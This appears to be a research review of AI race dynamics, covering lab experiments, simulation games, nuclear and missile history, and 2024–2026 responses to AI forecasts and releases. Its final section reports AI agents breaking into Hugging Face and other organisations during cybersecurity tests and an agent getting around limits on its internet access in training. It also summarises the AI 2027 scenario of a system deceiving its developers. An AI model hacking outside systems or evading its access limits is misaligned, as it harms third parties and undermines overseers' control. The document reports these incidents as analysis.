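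The rival's previous choice was a better predictor. In the main regressions, which cover 2,888 decisions by 338 people, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe roughly doubled if the rival had chosen it in the previous round. The effect is weaker in the type of regression that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others overall. In that regression, among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds were about a third higher if the rival had just chosen Unsafe, but this difference falls slightly short of statistical significance.

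The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The table shows how being one step further ahead changes a player's odds of choosing Unsafe, based on the regression most favourable to the title.

| Choices in the previous round | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe |
|---|---|
| Both Safe | 26% lower |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | 7% lower |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | 19% higher |
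| Both Unsafe | 23% higher |

Being ahead is associated with more caution only when the player has just chosen Safe. After an Unsafe choice, which was more common, it is associated with more recklessness. Even the 26% figure is barely statistically significant, and it is not significant if the regression omits the player's first choice in the race.

Any recklessness among followers may have a simpler explanation than fear. Under the rules, losers could not suffer a setback, so a player who had given up hope of winning could choose Unsafe and collect the higher immediate payment at no risk. A real developer that fell behind might still cause a disaster, and would suffer from it too.

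Fernández Domingos and Han's findings on rivals' choices and race position came from exploratory analyses, which they ran after their registered predictions failed. They warn that these are only associations, because each choice depends on the whole history of the race. They then built a model of four simple strategies, such as copying the rival's last move, that roughly reproduces the differences between treatments. They designed it after seeing how people played, so it needs a test on new data.

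The risk in this experiment fell only on the player who took it, whereas the danger in most AI race models falls on everyone. Players might be more careful if their choices could ruin someone else, or less careful if they bore only part of the harm.

The experiment doesn't test disclosure either, because in every treatment players could see their rival's previous choice, progress, earnings and accumulated risk, and they knew the same odds of the race ending. The results are evidence about how people react to a rival's position and behavior when they can see them, but not about whether hiding that information would make people act more safely. If players do copy what they see, seeing a rival's choices could make them more cautious as well as more reckless.

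### Role-playing an AI race

Simulation games can include treaties, spying and military force, which these laboratory races leave out. In Intelligence Rising, participants play governments and technology companies competing to develop "radically transformative AI". *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what the game's three lead facilitators learned from almost 200 hours of play, across 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

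In the games, several teams often reached the technology at about the same time. Companies generally stressed safety when talking to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Espionage was widespread, and theft of AI models or algorithms was among the most common events. Governments usually had to impose agreements to slow down, and deception was common even under these agreements. Races often split the players into national blocs, and the losing bloc used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI.

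The last pattern resembles the preventive conflict in bargaining models, and the deception suggests that companies' statements are poor evidence of their conduct. But the games are weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. The findings come from what facilitators recalled to an independent interviewer, and nobody compared games that differed only in whether players had a particular piece of information.

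The design of the game also shapes the outcome. Its rules put players in a race and assume rapid progress, and one of its stated purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks. Players may therefore act out the dangers they think the exercise is about. They also bring their own views to their roles. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that even American participants had trouble switching between playing a Democratic and a Republican president. The facilitators became much more worried about military conflict over AI as they ran the games, which may have biased their recollections.

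### A direct test of a timeline forecast

Experiments give reasonable support to the claim that rivals work hardest when they are level, but much less to the claims that followers give up and that effort rises near the finish. None of the experiments described here varied what rivals knew about each other's capabilities and then measured safety, which a test of Armstrong and colleagues' model would require. Nor did any vary the detection lag in a race that players could stop, or let a declining player attack a rising one. The effect of a public timeline forecast is also untested.

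A first test could use the two-laboratory game from the opening example. Pairs of strangers would see the payoff table and choose between Careful and Rush, with a new partner for each game. All players would know the odds of Near and Far, but only some pairs would see a perfect forecast before choosing. In theory, the forecast should cut average earnings from 6 to 4 when the odds are even, but raise them from 1.9 to 2.4 when the chance of Near is 90%.

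The loss at even odds would probably be smaller in practice, because many people cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma even when defecting would earn them more. If 40% of players stayed careful after a forecast of Near, average earnings would fall only to about 5. The experimenters should also average earnings over both forecasts, Near and Far, and register this measure in advance, because looking only at games with a forecast of Near would exaggerate the harm.

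Another version could separate the effect of a forecast from the effect of announcing it. Both players in each pair would receive a forecast that is right 70% of the time, but only some players would know that their rival had it too. In theory, those players should be more hesitant to rush after a forecast of Near.

The second test would adapt the 2026 AI race game so that a setback wiped out both players' earnings, whoever won. The chance of the race ending after each round would be either 25% or 5%, and half of the pairs would learn which at the start. This forecast should not reveal the exact final round, because players who know it have a separate reason to stop cooperating in that round. Within each half, players in some pairs would see each other's choices and players in the other pairs would not, which would show whether seeing those choices reduces any harm from the forecast.

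Such a test would need more people than the 2026 experiment, in which the largest difference between treatments was 8 percentage points, or about a third of a standard deviation. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size between two conditions would require about 140 players in each if everyone acted independently. Because partners influence each other, the test could need up to 280 per condition. Players in the 2026 experiment could earn at most £7, so at that rate, paying everyone who finished would cost less than £8,000 for four conditions of 280 people.

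## Weapons and space races: what the historical record shows

The governments that raced to build bombs and rockets in the twentieth century had far more at stake than the players in an experiment. Historians can now use declassified documents to check whether those governments were right about their rivals. Nobody can rerun the races with better information, but the record shows how leaders responded when they learned more.

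### Fear of a German atomic bomb

*The crucial letter that started the nuclear arms race* (2012) includes part of a letter that Albert Einstein wrote in March 1940, meant for President Roosevelt. Einstein warned that German interest in uranium had grown since the start of the war, and he named the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, the son of a senior German official, as one of those involved.

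The fear that Germany would build a bomb first was reasonable but mistaken. German scientists had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, but according to Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*, the Nazi government was at first in no rush to use the discovery. The physicist Werner Heisenberg later attributed its change of attitude to concern about an American bomb. In 1942 German officials decided against the huge industrial effort a bomb would have required.

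Fear of Germany and better forecasts both contributed to the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the atomic bomb. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that in 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 scientists had narrowed the range enough to forecast how long the work would take, and American spending rose sharply. The mistaken belief about Germany's progress and the accurate information about how far away a bomb was both encouraged the United States to hurry, and their effects are hard to separate.

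In November 1944 the American intelligence mission Alsos found Weizsäcker's papers in Strasbourg, which showed that Germany was far from building a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project soon afterwards because he thought it had lost its purpose, but almost all his colleagues stayed. They tested the first bomb in July 1945, ten weeks after Germany surrendered. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project kept taking unnecessary risks even when Germany was clearly going to lose the war.

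By then the United States had built the factories and was still fighting Japan, so learning the truth about Germany removed only one of its reasons to continue. In 1947 *Newsweek* quoted Einstein as saying that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail. (Emery-Xu and colleagues mistakenly say he wrote this to Roosevelt, who had died in 1945.) Reliable news about Germany might have changed what Einstein did in 1940, but it came too late to stop a programme that was close to success.

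### The silence in physics journals

Einstein's letter also mentioned a paper in which the physicist Leo Szilard described how to set off a chain reaction in uranium. Szilard had been urging his colleagues to keep such results secret. Enrico Fermi at first dismissed secrecy, but around 1940 American physicists began to withhold their work.

In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving in the Red Army, noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to recommend building a Soviet one, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. In 1940 Flyorov had helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split without any outside cause. Igor Golovin, who worked on the Soviet programme, recalled in a passage quoted by JF Ptak Science Books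 that the complete lack of an American response to this discovery helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were developing a bomb.

Flyorov's inference from the missing articles was only one influence on Stalin, and it had much less effect than seeing the weapon work. The Wilson Center describes the programme Stalin began in late 1942 or early 1943 as small, and says that both his scientists and intelligence reports prompted it. Igor Kurchatov, its scientific director, was still pleading for more support in September 1944. Stalin made the bomb a top priority only in August 1945, after the United States had dropped two on Japan.

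Publishing everything would also have been risky. In February 1941, before Flyorov wrote to Stalin, Maslov (1941), in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, used research papers, most of them published abroad, to argue for military work on atomic energy. Soviet scientists could learn from such papers how a bomb might work. When the papers later stopped appearing, they could infer that other countries were taking the idea seriously. Secrecy might have revealed less if it had begun before papers were appearing regularly enough for their absence to be noticed.

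### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Many Americans believed the Soviets would soon have hundreds of them, enough to destroy American bombers on the ground in a surprise attack. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief. According to *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a declassified CIA history, he claimed in February 1959 to have organised mass production of ICBMs, and American intelligence analysts accepted the claim as fact.

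The table shows how American estimates of the number of Soviet ICBM launchers changed. The September 1961 figures come from the US State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) and the rest from Parkinson and Potter. The US Air Force disagreed with the main estimate each time.

| Date of estimate | Main estimate for 1961 | Air Force estimate for 1961 | Main forecast for mid-1963 | Air Force forecast for mid-1963 |
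|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | 350–450 | 640 |
| August 1960 | – | – | 400 | 700 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | At least 120 | 150–300 | 550 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | About 50 | 75–125 | About 250 |
| Actual number | 4 | 4 | 91 | 91 |

The main estimate of Soviet ICBMs from February 1960 was 35 to 50 times too high for mid-1961. There were already signs that it was too high. By August 1959 the Soviet Union had tested 25 ICBMs, fewer than the 30 to 40 a panel of experts had expected. Analysts examined about 95 possible launch locations and could confirm only the test range. They also calculated that a force of 500 missiles might need up to half a million construction workers, but saw no trace of such an effort.

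Most agencies concluded that the Soviet programme was not a crash effort, but they still greatly overestimated its size. The Air Force argued that the United States had simply not found the missiles. It also had an interest in high estimates, which helped it justify buying more missiles.

Better evidence arrived in stages. An American satellite returned the first usable photographs of the Soviet Union in August 1960. In April 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, told his handlers that the missile gap was a hoax. That summer, analysts identified two ICBM complexes in satellite photographs. They then cut their estimate to 10–25 ICBM launchers, and their new forecast for mid-1963 proved correct. The feared ICBM force did not exist, but the danger to America's allies was real, because the analysts also confirmed that the Soviet Union had about 250–300 launchers for shorter-range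 missiles, most of them within reach of Western Europe.

In the JFK Library panel discussion *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the historian Tim Naftali explains that Khrushchev was bluffing because he was weak. Soviet leaders knew they were behind and feared that the United States would take advantage of it. John Prados adds that an American officer with access to the secret estimates was spying for Khrushchev, who could therefore see that the bluff was working.

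Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly revealing how few missiles it had. That is plausible, but Khrushchev had a reason to keep the number secret. Like the weak state in Fearon's bargaining model, he could expect his rival to demand more once it knew the truth.

### Whether the American build-up slowed

Senior American officials understood by about March 1961 that there was no missile gap, according to the journalist Fred Kaplan in the JFK Library discussion. That autumn they also had a much lower official estimate of Soviet missiles. If the false numbers had caused the build-up, correcting them should have slowed it.

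The plans hardly changed. In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, McNamara put the number of Soviet ICBM launchers at 25 to 50, but still recommended increasing US ICBMs and submarine-launched missiles from 122 in 1961 to 1,887 in 1967. He rejected the armed services' plan for 3,569 because the extra missiles would cost about $10 billion and destroy few additional targets, a reason that did not depend on the new count.

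The memorandum also helps explain why better information had so little effect. McNamara expected the Soviet Union to have 200 to 400 ICBMs in mid-1964, but he planned for the United States to have about 850, enough to match the Air Force's most pessimistic forecast. He planned for this many even though he was confident of detecting a larger Soviet build-up in time to respond. When a government prepares for the worst case, lowering its estimate of the most likely case may not change its plans unless its worst-case estimate also falls.

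Carl Kaysen, a White House adviser, noticed the same pattern in a 1963 comment that the US State Department has published. Between the 1961 and 1963 plans, the number of Soviet targets that the Pentagon considered most urgent fell from 1,225 to 750, while the planned American missile force barely changed, going from 1,987 missiles to 1,972. The justification for the missiles changed each year, from striking Soviet forces in 1961 to limiting damage to the United States in 1962 and guaranteeing the destruction of Soviet society in 1963. A covering note suggests that McNamara may have chosen the smallest numbers that the armed services would accept.

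The missile gap is therefore better evidence that a false forecast can enlarge a race than that it can start one. The United States had given its first ICBM top priority in 1955, before anyone spoke of a missile gap. Before Sputnik, President Eisenhower thought 20 to 40 long-range missiles would be enough, but by 1965 the country had built over 1,000. An accurate count in 1958 would have made such a large force harder to justify, but by 1961 the factories and contracts were in place and Kennedy had made his campaign promises.

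Publicising the truth may also have caused trouble. In October 1961 the deputy secretary of defense gave a speech that made American superiority clear. Naftali argues that Khrushchev, no longer able to bluff, tried to deter the United States by putting pressure on it around the world, and that this led to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. He points out that Kennedy could have used his private channel to Khrushchev instead of a public speech. Khrushchev had other motives in Cuba, including protecting an ally, so this is only one possible explanation. Still, it suggests that accurate news about who is ahead can be dangerous when it exposes the weaker side.

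### Sputnik

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Unlike Khrushchev's claims about missiles, this achievement was real, and anyone with a suitable radio could check it. The American government had known the Soviet Union was working on a satellite, but Eisenhower had not treated speed as a priority.

Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that after Sputnik, Eisenhower gave new priority to Vanguard, the delayed American satellite project. Vanguard's first attempt to launch a satellite failed in December 1957. They note that the United States succeeded in January 1958 with an Army rocket that the government had earlier passed over in favour of Vanguard. The United States therefore caught up within four months partly by using technology it already had.

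Accurate news sped up this race, and its publicity probably mattered as much as its content. American intelligence had already judged that the Soviet Union could launch a satellite in 1957. The launch of Sputnik that year turned a private assessment into common knowledge, so American leaders had to answer to voters and allies who knew that the United States had come second. From 1964 to 1966, the United States spent over 4% of its federal budget on its space agency, NASA. Sputnik alone doesn't explain the Moon landings, because later events, including Yuri Gagarin's flight in 1961, also intensified the race.

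Sputnik also misled Americans about what the Soviet Union would do next, even though the capability it demonstrated was real. The rocket that launched it was a version of the first Soviet ICBM, so Americans took the launch as evidence that a large missile force would follow. But the missile was a poor weapon. Parkinson and Potter explain that it was hard to handle, needed extensive support facilities and used fuel that could not stay in it for long. The Soviet Union built only a few and waited for a better design.

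### South Africa's hidden bombs

South Africa kept its nuclear weapons programme secret from the 1970s until 1993, when President F. W. de Klerk announced that the country had built six bombs and dismantled them. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that this secrecy prevented a race, because South Africa's rivals did not know how far behind they were and other countries did not realise how much progress it had made.

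They wrongly describe its first bomb, assembled in 1979, as thermonuclear. A thermonuclear weapon, or hydrogen bomb, gets much of its energy from fusion. South Africa's bombs used only fission, in a simple "gun-type" design that fires one piece of enriched uranium into another. The mistake makes the programme seem much closer to those of the superpowers than it was.

The secrecy was also incomplete. In 1977 a Soviet satellite photographed a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert, and the Soviet Union alerted the United States. Both countries and several others pressured South Africa, which called off its planned test. The United States also stopped exporting nuclear fuel to South Africa because the country refused inspections. Partial discovery therefore led to some restraint, although South Africa continued to build bombs.

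There is little reason to think that secrecy prevented a race. South Africa was fighting in Angola, but neither Angola nor South Africa's other neighbours had the industry to build nuclear weapons, so they could hardly have raced even if they had known everything about the programme. The superpowers already had thousands of warheads and no reason to speed up because of six more. The case shows that a country can hide the details of a small programme for years, but it doesn't show how a capable rival would have reacted to learning about it.

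### Testing the historical table

Emery-Xu and colleagues place four cases in a two-by-two table to illustrate their race model. Each entry gives the relative risk that the trailing country takes.

| Information about capabilities | Small gap with a capable leader | Large gap with a capable leader |
|---|---|---|
| Private | Low risk: South Africa's nuclear programme | High risk: the ICBM race |
| Public | High risk: the space race | Low risk: the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |

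As in the model, countries are encouraged to take risks when they know the gap between them is small and discouraged when they know it is large, but a weak country that does not know its rival's strength may still take risks.

The space race fits best, because the two sides were close and the Soviet lead was public. But most of the evidence concerns speed and spending, not safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, long after the race to the Moon had ended. The fire that killed three Apollo astronauts in January 1967 would be a more relevant example.

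In the ICBM race, the United States took the risk because it wrongly estimated that it was behind. The model cannot represent this mistake, because its countries may lack information about a rival but never hold false information. The number of missiles a country builds is also a poor measure of how carefully it develops them.

The Soviet Union, which really was behind, suffered a disaster in October 1960, when a new ICBM exploded at its test range while engineers, under pressure to launch quickly, were repairing it with the fuel on board. Parkinson and Potter report that informants told the CIA the explosion had killed or injured hundreds of people. This fits the idea that a country in second place cuts corners. But Soviet leaders knew they were behind, and the table predicts low risk when a large gap is known.

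South Africa doesn't belong in the small-gap column, because it was far behind the superpowers and far ahead of its neighbours. The entry for the Non-Proliferation Treaty is also doubtful. Under the treaty, most countries accept inspections and promise not to build nuclear weapons in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that racing would be futile for these countries because everyone knows how far behind they are. But India, Pakistan and North Korea were also far behind the superpowers, and they built bombs. They didn't need to overtake anyone, since even a small arsenal can deter an attack. The treaty's members may instead have held back because of its benefits, its inspections or their alliances.

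The table covers countries that are behind, so it leaves out the Manhattan Project, which Emery-Xu and colleagues discuss at length. In that project, as in the missile gap, the leading country hurried because it overestimated its rival. This pattern, which the table also leaves out, is arguably the clearest in the historical record.

The table has only one case in each cell, so it could not isolate the effect of information even if every entry were correct. The cases differ in technology, countries, decade, and whether the rivals were already at war. They are also famous because something dramatic happened. An accurate estimate that kept a government calm would attract much less attention from historians.

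Even a false alarm that analysts corrected early can be hard to interpret. In the mid-1950s, American analysts predicted that the Soviet Union would have 500 long-range bombers by 1961. CIA economists studied Soviet factories and showed that they could not be building nearly that many. But according to Kaplan, the fear persisted because officials decided that the Soviet Union must be building missiles instead, and they kept the figure of 500. A better historical test would compare the error in every American estimate of Soviet weapons, including the accurate ones, with what the United States bought over the next few years.

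## What AI developers and governments did when forecasts and capability news came out

Model releases and forecasts of AI progress have exact dates, so it is easy to check what developers and governments did next. It is much harder to tell why they did it, because nobody can see what they would have done without the news. The best clues are the plans they had already made and the reasons they gave.

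### An essay about 2027 and a call for a Manhattan Project

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had dismissed two months earlier, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page forecast that called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" (Aschenbrenner, 2024). He reasoned that OpenAI's models had gone from the level of a preschooler (GPT-2) to that of a clever high-school student (GPT-4) in four years. Computing power was growing about threefold a year and better algorithms were contributing another factor of about three, for a combined factor of about ten a year, or 10,000 over four years. He therefore expected another jump of the same size by 2027. AI systems would then take over AI research and might fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year. He thought the US government would have its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

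Most of this information was about distance, but Aschenbrenner also wrote about standing and danger. He predicted that American laboratories would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, according to extracts in Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). He also warned that reliably controlling AI much smarter than people was an unsolved problem. He concluded that the democracies had to win, though a reader could have taken his warning about control as a reason to slow down.

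The developers probably learned little from the essay. An AI governance expert told Fortune (2025) that its contents were already common wisdom inside the leading laboratories. Investors and officials, who had more to learn, passed it around. Its main effect was therefore to spread the developers' beliefs about distance to people who could give them money or political support.

Aschenbrenner launched a hedge fund at the same time. Hirshleifer had pointed out that people who have already placed their bets gain by publicising what they know, and Aschenbrenner said in a podcast interview, "If AGI were priced in tomorrow, you could maybe make 100x." This incentive doesn't make the forecast insincere, since a spokesperson told Fortune that he had almost all his wealth in the fund. By October 2025 the fund managed over $1.5 billion, and it had gained 47% after fees in the first half of that year.

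The fund nearly collapsed in July 2026, according to *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026). Business Insider's *Meet the Gen Z AI whiz* reported that the firm, once worth $20 billion, had to sell most of its public assets. This is weak evidence against the forecast, because an investor can be right about a technology and still pay too much for shares.

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) offers a different explanation for investment in AGI. He argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that promises about a vague and distant future keep attracting money because nobody can check them. This fits some AI company promises, but it fits Aschenbrenner less well because he named a year. Critics could respond directly to Aschenbrenner's assumptions, as Kannegieter (2024) did within two months in *AI Timelines and National Security*.

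In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a government body that advises Congress on relations with China, proposed something close to the project Aschenbrenner had predicted. Its twelve members unanimously backed the 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress*. The top recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The government would sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary would give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority for defence orders.

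The commissioners presented the recommendation mainly as a matter of national standing. One of them, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI (Martina and Tong, 2024). Helberg also advised the chief executive of Palantir, a software company with large defence contracts. Critics noted that the full report, at almost 800 pages, hardly mentions AGI outside the recommendation and gives no evidence of a Chinese programme to build it.

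Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, explained his reasoning to Axios (2025). He had told his colleagues to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to discover that China was further ahead than they thought. McNamara had planned American missile forces in a similar way, for the worst case rather than the most likely one. A report that China is behind will not much reassure someone who reasons like this. When asked about losing control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged risks but said he would rather the US government had it than the Chinese government.

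It isn't clear that Aschenbrenner's essay influenced the Commission. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe it as reportedly influential in American policy circles, and the Commission finished its work four months after the essay appeared. But people in Silicon Valley had discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years before Aschenbrenner brought the idea to a wider audience, according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025). The Washington Post reported in *Trump Allies Draft AI Order to Launch ‘Manhattan Projects’ for Defense* (2024) that in July 2024 Donald Trump's allies were also drafting an order for a series of "Manhattan Projects" in military technology. Kuiken's explanation depends on fear of China, not on AGI arriving in 2027. The essay may have made the proposal sound less strange, but there is no good evidence that it did more.

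The Commission can only recommend. In February 2025 its members were still taking the idea round Congress, which was busy with the budget.

### DeepSeek's R1 and the American response

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, an offshoot of a Chinese hedge fund, released R1, a model that anyone could download and run. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that R1 was about as good as OpenAI's o1 at mathematical and scientific reasoning. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens (short pieces of text), while OpenAI charged $15 for an early version of o1. DeepSeek said the computing used to train the underlying model cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. An outside estimate for GPT-4 was $79 million. Most of the evidence for DeepSeek's efficiency came from the company itself, and later analysts questioned it.

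The release showed that a Chinese developer was closer to the leaders than many Americans had assumed, which is information about standing. It also seemed to show that a company could build a strong reasoning model for much less money, which could encourage developers that had thought they couldn't afford to compete. A rival's success provides both kinds of information in Choi's model of research races.

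Specialists noticed R1 at once, and the wider public noticed a week later. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) dates the peak of mainstream attention to 27 January, by which time DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's American app store. That day Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, lost nearly $600 billion in market value. DeepSeek had published the $5.6 million figure in December, but, as with Sputnik, the strongest reaction came when everyone could see that everyone else had noticed.

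OpenAI seemed to respond quickly. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) records two price cuts within days. It also describes the release of a new reasoning model, o3-mini, on 31 January as a response to DeepSeek, although OpenAI had announced the model in December and had already said it would come out around the end of January. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave better evidence of acceleration when he wrote on 27 January that the company would bring some releases forward. His statement suggests that news about a rival can speed up a developer's schedule, but Altman also had a commercial reason to promise customers better products soon, and the statement doesn't show that OpenAI did less safety testing.

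The political response is even harder to separate from existing plans. President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American companies but also welcomed cheaper ways to build AI (Nolan, 2025, *Trump calls DeepSeek a ‘wake-up call’ for U.S. tech*). Randall Schriver, the Commission's vice chair, told Axios that the timing was helpful because the administration was considering tighter export controls. DeepSeek could equally have been an argument against the controls, since it built R1 in spite of them. Kahn (2025), in *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout*, questioned whether R1 threatened the controls, or Nvidia, as much as many people assumed.

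Two of the largest American initiatives began before the panic over DeepSeek's R1. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres, the day after R1 came out, too soon to have been a response. In July 2025 the White House published an AI plan entitled *Winning the Race*. O'Melveny's *Trump Administration Releases AI Action Plan and Issues Executive Orders* (2025) explains that the plan fulfilled an order Trump had signed on 23 January. R1 may have influenced its contents, but officials were going to write a plan anyway.

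Companies also cited the race in arguments about other matters. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI opposed restrictions on the use of copyrighted material by saying that they would damage America's chances against China. News that a rival is close gives a developer both a reason to hurry and a better argument against rules it already disliked.

### What share prices reveal

Eighteen months later another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3, a model close to the frontier. Running a standard set of tests on K3 cost only 29% less than running them on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and K3 was about half as fast. The R1 and K3 releases both showed that a Chinese company had nearly caught up, but only R1 suggested that frontier AI had become much cheaper, so Taboga compares how markets reacted to them.

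| Change in price | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| MiniMax | – | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | – | −35.1% |

The broad American indices fell by almost the same amount after R1 and Kimi K3, but different companies lost the most. After R1, investors sold chipmakers because they expected developers to need fewer chips. After Kimi K3, the biggest losers were Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese developers that sold similar models and had few other businesses. The same news about China's standing can therefore affect competitors very differently, depending on what it implies about costs.

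Taboga does not claim that the releases caused these movements. Companies were announcing earnings in both periods, and in July 2026 investors were also reassessing chipmakers and reacting to renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. His choice of dates also matters, because R1 had already been out for four days when his first period begins.

Taboga finds that demand for AI chips held up over the next year and a half, despite investors' fears, and that people used both open and closed models more. Some investors had expected this. Fortune reports that Aschenbrenner's fund had already been following DeepSeek and bought shares during the panic. American laboratories released their own open-weight models after R1 and quickly released new products after Kimi K3. This looks like competition speeding up, though all of these companies release new models every few months anyway.

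*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) covers 29 releases of frontier models by American developers and DeepSeek, which gives a more typical picture than two dramatic weeks. Before each release, it ranks companies by their exposure to AI, measured by how closely their shares had followed AI-related share prices over the previous 13 weeks. Around the release dates, shares in the most exposed companies did better than shares in the least exposed. Investors therefore seem to treat a new frontier model as good news for the industry, and rising share prices make it easier for companies to pay for more chips and data centres.

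Such studies can come closer to isolating the effect of a release. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), for example, adjusts bond yields around release dates for general market volatility and the tone of the news. But even a perfect study of prices would measure only what investors expected. To find out whether a release makes rivals less careful, researchers would need to know how long each rival had planned to test its next model and whether it shortened the tests afterwards. Developers rarely publish their testing schedules, so outsiders usually can't make this comparison.

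### AI 2027 and a popular trend line

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about how superintelligence might arrive. A fictional American company called OpenBrain automates programming in early 2027, and China steals one of its models. OpenBrain then uses AI to speed up its research, and in the autumn its staff find signs that their newest system is deceiving them.

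The story has two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps going because its Chinese rival is only months behind, and the AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, the company slows down and builds a system it can understand better. The company's choice depends on whether news of danger outweighs news of a close rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who argue against racing, note that Kokotajlo and his colleagues predict a race between the United States and China but do not endorse one.

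The most prominent known reader was Vice President J. D. Vance, who told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read the scenario. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause too. Even after reading the warning, he saw China as the main obstacle to acting on it. One interview can't show whether the scenario changed his mind, and Vance had been sceptical of AI regulation before it came out.

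A survey could test the effect of such forecasts by telling some respondents, chosen at random, that experts expect AGI in 2028 and telling the others that experts expect it in 2048. Researchers would then ask both groups whether their country should speed up, slow down or seek an agreement with rivals. Comparing people who already believe in different dates would be less useful, because those who expect AGI soon may differ from the others in many other ways, including where they work.

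Many recent forecasts draw on the same measurements, made by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In January 2026 METR calculated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. A correction in March lowered the estimates for recent models by up to a fifth.

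The choice of trend makes a large difference. If task length starts at 16 hours and doubles every 196 days, it reaches about a week and a half of full-time work after one year. If it doubles every four months, it reaches about three weeks, and if it doubles every 89 days, about seven weeks.

Organisations with quite different interests use METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. Accepting the trend in them evidently doesn't commit anyone to racing. The AI developer Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that this length was doubling roughly every four months, and that AI might do tasks lasting weeks in 2027 if the trend continued. The UK government's AI Security Institute got a similar rate from METR's stricter measure, which requires models to succeed 80% of the time. The AI Futures Project used about the same rate when it updated its timelines. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also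 cite METR's original research as one reason to expect further rapid progress.

Morris and Shin described a wider risk, that everyone relies on the same public number and shares its errors. By May 2026, METR warned that its tests could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours, which the best models had already reached. Companies and officials were therefore extrapolating the trend from its latest and least certain values. It is not known whether any developer has changed its plans because of the trend, and the largest developers can learn more from testing their own unreleased models.

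### Calls to slow down in 2026

Forecasts that advanced AI will arrive sooner do not always encourage racing. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated about a 60% chance that AI would build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. A month later Anthropic reported that Claude was writing over 80% of the code that the company added to its products and systems. Yet by September the heads of several leading developers were supporting a slower pace.

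Serious accidents happened in between. From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part in the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests.

The accidents explain the pauses better than the forecasts do. In August OpenAI announced it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic said it had suspended some of its riskier training and outside cybersecurity tests. On 20 September an OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access during training, and within days OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. In each case the company stopped activities like those that had gone wrong. The forecasts of May and June had not led to comparable pauses before the accidents.

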